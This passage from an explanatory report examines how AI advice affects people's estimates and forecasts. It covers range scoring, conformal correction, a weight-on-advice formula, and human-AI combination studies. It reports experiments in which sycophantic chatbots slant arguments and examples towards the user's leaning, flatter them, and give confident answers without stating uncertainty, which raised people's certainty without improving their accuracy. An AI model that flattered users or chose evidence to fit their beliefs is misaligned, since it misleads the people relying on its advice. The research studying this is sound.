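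A model could capture every true value by giving very wide ranges, so a fair score must also penalise width. For a 90% range, the interval score adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose a renovation costs $130,000. In thousands of dollars, a range of $80,000 to $100,000 scores 20 for its width plus 600 for missing by 30, a total of 620. A range of $60,000 to $140,000 scores 80. Qin and Andriushchenko used a version based on logarithms so that questions with large numbers wouldn't dominate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on it because its ranges were wide but still missed about a third of the true values.

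Asking a model for more certainty may not make its ranges usefully wider. In Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), *LLMs are Overconfident*, models estimated quantities such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained 63% of the answers, and its 99% ranges contained 64%. The models tested were small and are now old. Larger models in *QuantSightBench* widened their ranges when asked for more certainty, but not by enough.

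### Correcting ranges with past results

Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses a model's past misses to decide how much to widen its next range. Suppose a company has a model's 90% ranges for nine finished projects and their actual durations. It measures how far each duration fell outside its range and sorts the misses from smallest to largest. To find which miss to use, it adds one to the number of projects, multiplies by 0.9 and rounds up. This gives 9, so the company uses the ninth miss, which is the largest. If that was five weeks, it extends both ends of the next range by five weeks, turning 10 to 14 weeks into 5 to 19.

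The method needs at least nine past projects to give a finite 90% range. With that many, its ranges are guaranteed to contain the actual figure at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the original ranges were, provided the new project is comparable to the past ones. In the researchers' test, which used 500 questions to set the correction, the corrected 99% ranges contained about 99% of the answers.

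This version of the method widens the range equally at both ends. Even if every past project ran late, the company would still make the earliest finishing date five weeks earlier, and someone who wanted good news could plan around that date. Correcting each end separately would avoid this but would require more past projects.

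## How AI advice changes a person's estimate

A model's estimate affects a plan only if the planner adjusts their own estimate towards it. People often adjust part of the way. A conversation with the model can also leave their estimate unchanged but make them more confident in it.

### A simple formula for advice

The formula below is an illustration, not an experimental result. A person expects a job to take $H$ days, and a model would estimate $M$ days if it had not seen that figure. When the person mentions $H$, the model's answer moves a share $s$ of the way towards it. The person then moves a share $w$ of the way from their own figure to the model's answer. Researchers call $w$ the weight on advice. The final estimate is:

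$$F = H + w(1-s)(M-H)$$

Suppose the person expects 30 days, the model's estimate would be 50 days if it hadn't seen that number, $s$ is 0.5 and $w$ is 0.4. The model outputs 40, and the person moves from 30 to 34. If the person had not mentioned the 30 days, the model would have output 50 and the person would have moved to 38.

| Situation | $M$ | $s$ | Model's answer | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
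| Cautious model, doesn't see the 30 days | 50 | 0 | 50 | 38 |
| Cautious model, sees the 30 days | 50 | 0.5 | 40 | 34 |
| Cautious model, repeats the 30 days | 50 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Optimistic model, doesn't see the 30 days | 20 | 0 | 20 | 26 |
| Optimistic model, sees the 30 days | 20 | 0.5 | 25 | 28 |

A person's optimism falls if the model's own estimate is longer than theirs and grows if it is shorter. It stays the same if the two estimates match, if the person ignores the advice, or if the model only repeats the person's figure. Mentioning the 30 days halves the effect of the advice in both directions, so it also partly protects the person when the model's own estimate is shorter than theirs. Optimism can grow even when the model's own estimate is longer, if sycophancy pushes its answer past the person's figure ($s$ above 1). For example, if the model's own estimate is 50 days but it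 answers 25, the person ends up at 28.

The formula leaves out how sure the person is. In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne describes work by MIT researchers who distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. Numerical sycophancy raises $s$, while verbal sycophancy could raise $w$ or make the person more certain without changing any number.

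### How much weight people give to an AI's figure

Older research cited in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that people usually move towards another person's advice but give too much weight to their own first judgement. They seem to give AI advice a similar weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made numerical forecasts, saw a recommendation and could then revise. The estimated weight they gave the advice was 0.65 for a source called "enterprise AI" (about 0.4 to 0.8) and 0.55 for one called "personal AI" (about 0.4 to 0.7), with wide margins of error in both cases.

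These weights depend on the method. The same study calculated the share of the distance from their forecast to the advice that people moved in each round, leaving out rounds where the advice was within five units of the forecast. By this measure, the weight was 0.41 for personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. The first method gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the person's forecast, which may explain part of the gap.

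When participants saw both AI recommendations, they gave their own forecast a weight of only 0.35. Relying on the AI this much would help if the two recommendations contained different information. But Spiro found that models often share the same errors, so a planner who consults two of them may give more weight to the same mistake.

Confident people seem to take less advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, with the help of an AI's recommendation. Those who were 40 points more confident in their own judgement, on a scale from 0 to 100, gave the AI about 0.11 less weight. Those who rated the AI's accuracy 40 points higher gave it about 0.14 more. These are correlations, but if they hold for projects, the planners who are most confident of finishing early will give the least weight to an AI's warning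 that they won't.

People don't always follow an adviser they trust. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups. An adviser may have less to contribute to a donation decision than to a schedule, because a donation depends largely on a person's values.

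The reasons given for the advice matter too. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

### Confident wording

People also respond to how sure an answer sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed a difficult geography question and the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", to bilingual participants, who then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They never saw the full answer, so their choice could depend only on the wording and on what they thought of the AI and the question.

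When the wording expressed strong certainty, participants relied on the answer about 65% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers measured how often models were wrong when they used such wording. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough probability that an answer worded this way is wrong and the person relies on it anyway:

| Language | Reliance on confident answers | GPT-4o wrong when confident | Wrong and relied on |
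|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the last figure ranged from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese. These are older models, and newer ones may make fewer confident mistakes.

The Japanese results also show why adding cautious phrases may not be enough. GPT-4o used uncertain wording more often in Japanese than in the other languages, but participants were also more willing to rely on answers with such wording.

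Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on a model's plain statements even more than on its strongly worded ones, and that models rarely state how sure they are unless asked. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced this lack of stated uncertainty to post-training, because the people who rated answers for training tended to dislike expressions of uncertainty. People may therefore give too much weight to a reply of just "40 days".

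Confident wording can make a plan more or less optimistic, depending on the advice. Suppose that, in the example, the model has seen the person's 30-day estimate and confident wording increases the weight the person gives its advice from 0.4 to 0.8. The cautious model's advice then raises the estimate to 38 days instead of 34, and the optimistic model's advice lowers it to 26 instead of 28.

### When the AI's figure becomes the anchor

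A person's estimate can depend on which model they ask. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* describes a 2024 experiment in which participants chose how to invest a pension, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their choice, which 81% did. Most moved in the recommended direction, but they still gave considerable weight to their first choice and often made changes the AI had not suggested.

Two models given identical information could recommend quite different portfolios, and a substantial part of that difference carried over into people's choices. The same would happen with a schedule. If two managers expect the same job to take 30 days and both give the AI's advice a weight of 0.4, their revised estimates will be eight days apart if the AI tells one 40 days and the other 60.

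This resembles anchoring but doesn't prove it, because moving part of the way towards an informed recommendation can be sensible.

Some participants in the pension experiment wrongly believed that their own portfolio was better than the recommended one in every respect. They changed their choices as much as everyone else, but less of the change was towards the recommendation. So a planner who changes the plan after a warning has not necessarily accepted the warning.

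An experiment with stock forecasts suggests that AI advice can make people more optimistic. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) report in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* that they asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Participants first made a private forecast, then half consulted ChatGPT and the others talked to their peers (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*).

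The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, while those who talked to peers became more conservative. The ChatGPT users' forecasts also became less accurate, but they covered only one share over one month, and a rise in its price could easily have made the optimistic forecasts more accurate. The shift towards optimism is more informative, and it fits Chen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's own forecasts of stock returns were too high.

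The executives made their own forecasts first, so the change in their estimates could be measured. Someone who asks the model before making an estimate has no figure of their own to compare with the advice. They see the model's number first, much like the customer's expectation in the experiment with software professionals, and may not notice its influence on their estimate.

### An experiment with supportive advice

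Many researchers expect agreeable chatbots to push people further in the direction they already favour, making hopeful planners more hopeful and worried planners more worried. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with about 1,500 American adults and 30 decision tasks, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much paid work to take on.

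Each participant did ten tasks. After reading a task, they chose which of two directions they were leaning in, such as taking on more jobs or fewer. They then made some decisions without help and others after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. Each chat started with a prepared message that mentioned their leaning. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, with or without an added instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

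The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of its arguments supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the version with the added instruction.

Yet the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chat, their average decisions were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much decisions typically vary). The chat reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both groups moved similar distances towards the middle. The more supportive chatbot reduced the gap by only 0.03, which could be due to chance.

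These results surprised specialists. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups further apart.

The advice formula gives a similar pattern. If two people with different estimates consult the same model, the gap between them shrinks by the fraction $w(1-s)$. With the values used earlier, that is $0.4 \times 0.5$, or a fifth. The match with the experiment is a coincidence and doesn't confirm those values, because a weight of 0.2 with a model whose estimate didn't depend on the person's leaning would shrink the gap just as much.

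Advice can also bring people's estimates closer together without making them less optimistic on average. Suppose two planners expect a job to take 20 and 40 days, it will actually take 60, and both receive a model's estimate of 30 days. If each planner gives the advice a weight of 0.4, their estimates move to 24 and 36 days. The gap between them shrinks from 20 days to 12, but their average is still 30 days, half the actual time.

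### Stock forecasts and belief updating

Two of the tasks most resemble estimates. In the stock-forecasting task, participants predicted what $100 invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be worth after three years. Their predictions could lean towards larger gains, or towards losses and small gains.

In the belief-updating task, participants estimated the probability that a red marble was drawn from a red bag rather than a blue one. The red bag holds 60% red marbles and the blue bag 40%, but the blue bag was twice as likely to be chosen. The odds of the red bag start at 1 to 2, and drawing a red marble multiplies them by 60/40, which gives 1.5 to 2, or a probability of about 43%.

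Conlon and Schwardmann plot the effect for each task but give figures only for groups of tasks. Neither the marble problem nor the stock forecast showed a statistically significant widening of the gap. The only task that came close was a question about how much people would pay for coffee. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, including the marble problem, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.18 standard deviations. In the five financial tasks, including the stock forecast, it narrowed the gap by 0.15, though this result was only marginally significant.

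In the financial tasks, people who leaned towards the higher answer lowered their answers by 0.17 standard deviations, while the others hardly changed theirs. This doesn't necessarily mean they became less optimistic, because the higher answer meant a bigger market gain in one task and a bigger tax bill in another.

### What happened to confidence

The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident that their decision was the best one, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on the rest. Some of this added confidence was justified, because their errors on the tasks with a correct answer shrank by 0.12 standard deviations.

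The more supportive chatbot raised confidence by 0.17 and 0.19 standard deviations, at least as much as the ordinary one. Its effect on errors was smaller and not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between tasks and people. It also made participants surer that the right answer lay on the side they already favoured, but barely changed their decisions. In a project, advice like this could leave an estimate at 30 days while making the planner less likely to allow for a delay.

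### Certainty without progress

Other experiments have found stronger effects on certainty. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics such as gun control and immigration. Talking to sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect.

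In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), participants rated their attitude to gun control and their certainty before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot either to validate or to question the person's view, or gave it no special instructions. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs.

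*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how agreeable advice could make even a perfectly logical person more certain. This can happen when an AI chooses examples to fit what the person already believes, and the person mistakes them for independent evidence.

Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that jobs like hers usually take one month or two. If one month is usual, 80% of past jobs took a month, and if two months is usual, only 20% did. She tells a chatbot that she expects a month, and it gives her an example of a job that took a month. If she treats the example as a random past job, her belief that one month is usual should rise from 50% to 80%, and a second such example should raise it to 94%. Another planner who said "two months" would see two-month examples and become equally sure of the opposite. Because the chatbot matches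 its examples to what each planner said, neither has learned how long such jobs usually take.

Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average across many such people, beliefs don't move towards the truth at all:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Here $h$ is a possible explanation, $d_0$ is what the person knew at the start and $d_1$ is the example from the AI. The left side is the average belief after the example, and the right side is the belief before it. Each person can still become more certain as the examples accumulate.

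The researchers tested this by asking 557 people to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might next see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which disproves it. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it.

| How GPT-5.1 chose the examples | Participants who found the rule |
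|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Told to be agreeable, free to choose examples | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

The chatbot without special instructions hindered discovery and raised confidence about as much as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Random examples worked best, but more people in that group didn't complete the final confidence rating, so those who did may have been somewhat more determined.

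### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the comparison groups. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts. According to The Decoder, in invented scenarios people who received sycophantic advice were 43% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right, and in live chats they were 25% more convinced. The comparison was with a less agreeable AI, which was instructed to be critical in the scenarios. The difference could be because flattery raised people's conviction, criticism lowered it, or both.

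| Experiment | Chatbot | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No chat | Decisions moved closer together and confidence rose |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to build confidence | No chat | Decisions hardly changed and confidence rose |
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | Chat about pets | Attitudes became more extreme and certain |
| Batista and Griffiths | Ordinary | AI giving random examples | Fewer people found the rule |
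| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic | Less agreeable AI | People were more convinced they were right |

An ordinary chatbot can therefore be better than no advice, as Conlon and Schwardmann found, but worse than a more independent adviser, as Batista and Griffiths found.

The chatbot's instructions also matter. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, only of models told to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.1. All raised more supporting than opposing arguments, but none was as one-sided as the chatbot told to build confidence. Ordinary models may therefore entrench opinions less than specially instructed ones do. A planner who asks for reasons a schedule will work could still get a similarly one-sided reply.

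The experiments also measured different things. Political attitudes are often part of a person's identity, and there may be no fact that settles them. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks involved facts or calculations that a chatbot could supply. In the number game, people needed an example that broke their rule, and an agreeable chatbot was unlikely to provide one.

Researchers also disagree about how well people allow for flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users expect flattery and correct for it. If a model usually takes ten days off an estimate to please a hopeful planner, someone who knows this can read "40 days" as 50. They found that the chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, but by only 0.10 among the rest. This fits their explanation, though the two groups may differ in other ways. In Batista and Griffiths's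 account, the user doesn't know that the examples are slanted and so can't correct for the slant. Consistent with this, participants in Rathje and colleagues' study saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

Two studies found that what a chatbot tells people matters more than its tone. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of supporting and opposing arguments predicted decisions better than flattery did. In Rathje and colleagues' study, one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Politely citing three similar jobs that ran late may therefore do more to correct an optimistic schedule than a blunt reply without evidence.

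## Whether people and AI together estimate better than either alone

If a person expects a project to take 30 days, an AI estimates 50, and the person settles on 38, the final figure is a weighted average of the two estimates. Whether it is likely to be more accurate than either one depends on the errors the person and the AI usually make.

### What averaging does to errors

An estimator's errors have two parts. Bias is the average signed error over many jobs, and random error is the scatter around that average. Suppose a person and a model both estimate a job and we take the midpoint. The midpoint's bias is the average of their two biases. The variance of its random error (the standard deviation squared) is:

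$$\text{Variance of midpoint} = \frac{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_M^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_M}{4}$$

Here $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_M$ are the standard deviations of the person's and the model's errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. When the random errors are equally large, averaging shrinks them by 29% if they are uncorrelated and not at all if they are perfectly correlated.

Suppose a person and an AI model each estimate a set of jobs that take 50 days each, and both have a random error of 10 days. In one case, the person's estimates are 10 days too low on average and the model's are 10 days too high. In the other, both are 10 days too low on average. The typical error below is the square root of the average squared error, so it includes both bias and random error.

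| | Opposite biases | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Person's bias (days) | −10 | −10 |
| Model's bias (days) | +10 | −10 |
| Midpoint's bias (days) | 0 | −10 |
| Typical error of either one alone | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Typical error of midpoint, unrelated random errors | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| Typical error of midpoint, correlation of 0.8 | 9.5 | 13.8 |

Averaging a person's estimate with an AI's cancels opposite biases, but it doesn't remove a shared one, even if their random errors are unrelated. If both estimates are optimistic, the average is a little steadier but just as optimistic.

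A plain average of two estimates can be less accurate than the better estimate alone. If neither estimator is biased and their errors are uncorrelated, the average is more accurate only when the worse estimator's random error is less than 1.73 times the better one's. For two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77, the mean correlation Spiro found, the limit falls to about 1.13, so the second model has to be nearly as accurate as the first for an equal average to help.

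### An early experiment with GPT-4

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a late-2023 experiment in which 991 people answered six questions about the end of that year, such as where a stock index would close and how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptionally accurate record in forecasting tournaments. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker chatbot that would not make forecasts.

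Average error was 24% lower than the control group's among people using the superforecasting GPT-4 assistant and 28% lower among those using the overconfident one. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups was not statistically significant. This is odd because the overconfident assistant forecast poorly on its own. All six of its answers were too high, by between 13% and 471%, while the superforecasting assistant's answers ranged from 55% too low to 20% too high.

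Much of the odd result came from one question about bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. The true figure was enormous, and many participants' answers were far too low, perhaps because some confused the hash rate with bitcoin's price in dollars. The median answer in the overconfident group was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, which happened to bring it closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the data, so it needs to be repeated on new data.

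Even then, bad advice seemed to help, likely in part because many people had little idea of the right order of magnitude. On the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide, the overconfident group's average error was less than a tenth of the control group's, although the assistant's own answer was 46% too high. Advice with an error of that size greatly helps someone who is wrong by a factor of ten, but it would do little for a builder whose estimates are usually 20% too low.

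Schoenegger and colleagues compared people who had a strong assistant with people who had a weak one. They had no group without a chatbot, and they didn't test whether people with GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone, so their results don't show whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

### When the combination beats its better half

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation, with a small correction.

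On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on this scale, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The second difference varied greatly depending on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the combination outperformed both, beating the person by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

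One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns with AI systems of equal accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. People who were poor at spotting fake reviews, for example, had no good way to tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

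About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, so they may not apply to estimates of days or dollars. Most of the AI systems were also not language models. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI only. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (by 0.35).

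The loss of 0.35 is based on the 171 results that included the AI working alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Comparing a combination with the better of the two estimates is also a demanding standard. A planner seldom knows beforehand which estimate will be better, so a combination can be a sensible choice even when it doesn't meet that standard.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. For an estimate, the person might list the approvals the job needs while the model supplies typical durations. The link between dividing the work and better results is only a correlation, though, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

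### How models compare with expert forecasters

If the result depends on whether the person or the model is stronger, it matters how good the models have become. They have improved quickly, and most of the recent evidence comes from forecasts of public events. In an early test, *Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2023) compared retail sales forecasts from 123 people and five models. ChatGPT-4 and Bing were about as accurate as the people, and the other three models were worse.

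The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which AI forecasting programs (bots) and professional forecasters answer the same questions. It compares the combined forecasts of the ten bots that did best on other questions with the combined forecasts of ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

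| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the professionals'. A score of −20 means the bots' probability was typically about 18% lower than the professionals'. A score of −0.3 means it was about 0.3% lower, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. Professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten.

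Results from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, are similar. An earlier update from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led LLMs by 0.017 on the Brier score. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, also from the institute, reported that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

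Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest here because "Superforecaster" is its trademark, but the institute also lists this weakness among its caveats. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because the professionals and the bots answer the same questions in the same season.

A different problem, raised in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), is that a good AI forecast on some ForecastBench questions already contains a good deal of human judgement. These questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Forecasters receive that price with the question. As of August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price and none had reliably beaten it.

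We can still conclude that the best AI systems forecast public events better than most people who might consult them. The meta-analyses found that when the AI is better than the person, the person gains from using it but often makes its answer worse. A private project may be different, because the planner knows things about the team and the client that aren't in the news.

### People working with the models

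*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot study that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Seventy-eight students and other adults in Berkeley worked in teams of three on live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and each person entered their own forecast. Fourteen of the 26 teams could use one of four language models, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro.

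Afterwards, Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 25.

| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |
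| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The people who reasoned with the model did slightly better than any model alone, the best of which scored 4.6. Those who used it to check a guess did worse than people with no AI, and worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to reinforce what they already thought. This is a concern for planners, many of whom probably write a schedule first and then ask an AI whether it looks right.

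But the groups are tiny, and nobody assigned people to them. The nine who reasoned with the model also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so we can't tell whether their method or their temperament made the difference. Weighting the three groups by size gives an average of about 13.6 for everyone who had AI, which is only a little better than the people without it and much worse than the models alone. The pilot's overall result is therefore consistent with the meta-analyses.

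### Combining forecasts by formula

A formula can also combine the human and AI forecasts, so nobody has to decide when to trust the AI. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested this on 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast, usually from a prediction market or a crowd of forecasters and sometimes from a statistical model. Four open language models made their own forecasts without seeing the existing ones.

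The best model alone had a Brier score 24.9% worse than the existing forecast. Yet combining the sources improved on the existing forecast by 3.35% (the 95% interval runs from 1.8% to 4.9%), so here the combination beat both. A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one if its disagreements tend to point towards the truth. Tiwari and colleagues derive how much weight it should get. In the notation used earlier for the person's estimate $H$ and the model's estimate $M$, with $T$ for the actual result, the best share of the distance to move is:

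$$w^* = -\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(M-H)(H-T)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(M-H)^2\right]}$$

The weight is positive if the model tends to be higher than the person on jobs that the person underestimates. The same formula works for durations. Suppose a planner has three finished jobs:

| Job | Planner's estimate (days) | Model's estimate (days) | Actual (days) | Moving 40% of the way (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
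| A | 10 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| Typical error | 6.3 | 9.4 | – | 1.2 |

The products in the numerator add up to −290 and the squares in the denominator to 725, which gives a weight of 0.4. The model is less accurate than the planner, but its estimates are higher on the two jobs that the planner underestimates most. Real gains are much smaller, because the weight has to be calculated from earlier jobs and a model's estimates rarely offset the planner's errors this well.

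When the models saw the existing forecast before making their own, the benefit of combining forecasts fell by about half, as the anchoring experiments would suggest. The models also contributed more where few people had traded or forecast. A person planning alone might therefore gain more, but the study didn't test individuals.

Other experiments with mixed groups had similar results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes work by Abels and Lenaerts (2025), who formed groups of 2 to 16 members, made up of people, models or both. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. Individual models were more accurate than individual people, but the people's answers varied more.

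In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had people trade alongside software agents in prediction markets on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the study. The agents were simple trading programs trained on 402 earlier replications, not language models. The mixed markets matched or beat the agent-only markets in four of the six fields but did worse in marketing and education.

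### When everyone asks the same model

Advice can make each person's estimate more accurate but the group's average less accurate. Suppose 25 planners estimate the same job, each with an independent random error of 10 days, so most of the error cancels in their average. They then consult a model that gives everyone the same answer. The model is unbiased, with its own independent random error of 10 days, and each planner moves 40% of the way towards its answer. Each planner's random error is now smaller, but all the estimates share part of the model's error, which averaging doesn't remove.

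| | Typical error of one planner (days) | Typical error of the average (days) |
|---|---|---|
| No shared bias, without the model | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| No shared bias, with the model | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| All 10 days too optimistic, without the model | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| All 10 days too optimistic, with the model | 9.4 | 7.3 |

If the planners share no bias, using the model doubles the error of their average estimate. If they are all too optimistic, averaging their different estimates doesn't correct the optimism, but an unbiased model improves both the individual estimates and the average. Loss of diversity therefore matters less for the planning fallacy than for errors that differ from person to person, unless the model is optimistic too.

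In the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, each group's answer was its median forecast. Without the bitcoin question, the median's average error was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. The overconfident assistant improved individual forecasts by 29% but nearly doubled the group's error. That result is fragile, because the same group had the best median of the three when the bitcoin question was included. Chakravorti and colleagues cite research by Fügener and others that also found AI advice improved individual accuracy but harmed the wisdom of crowds.

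Asking more models doesn't necessarily restore the lost variety. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, compared with −0.3 for the ten best. Some of that gap must come from including less accurate bots. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. Giving each model different evidence also reduced herding. Colleagues who paste the same plan into the same chatbot are using neither different models nor different evidence.

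### Project durations and costs

No published experiment seems to have tested a person's estimate, a language model's estimate and their combined estimate against the actual duration or cost of a real project. The nearest work is a study of ship refits by Li and others. According to Chakravorti and colleagues, it compared experts' estimates of task durations, forecasts from historical data, and a combination of expert judgement and machine learning. The combination was more accurate and led to more robust schedules. But the machine learning relied on a set of records, and someone asking a chatbot usually has nothing comparable to give it.

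The time horizon of an estimate may also matter. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a large field experiment on retail demand by Revilla and others. Automated forecasts did best over short periods with high uncertainty, while human adjustments improved accuracy over longer periods in more stable conditions. Projects often combine a long horizon with high uncertainty, so neither finding clearly applies to them.

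Evidence from financial forecasting is mixed. A 2023 study by Li and others, cited by Abolghasemi and colleagues, suggested that ChatGPT could correct human analysts' optimism about company performance. But in the Nvidia experiment described earlier, executives who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate.

For software, people may estimate better than AI. On Anthropic's tickets, the developers' estimates followed the actual times more closely than Claude's did. If the pattern in the meta-analyses holds for durations, developers who consulted a model could do better than either alone. That would also depend on whether the model overestimates large software projects, which would cancel some of the developers' optimism, or underestimates them too. Nobody has measured this for current models.

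## Underestimating the time that work with AI takes

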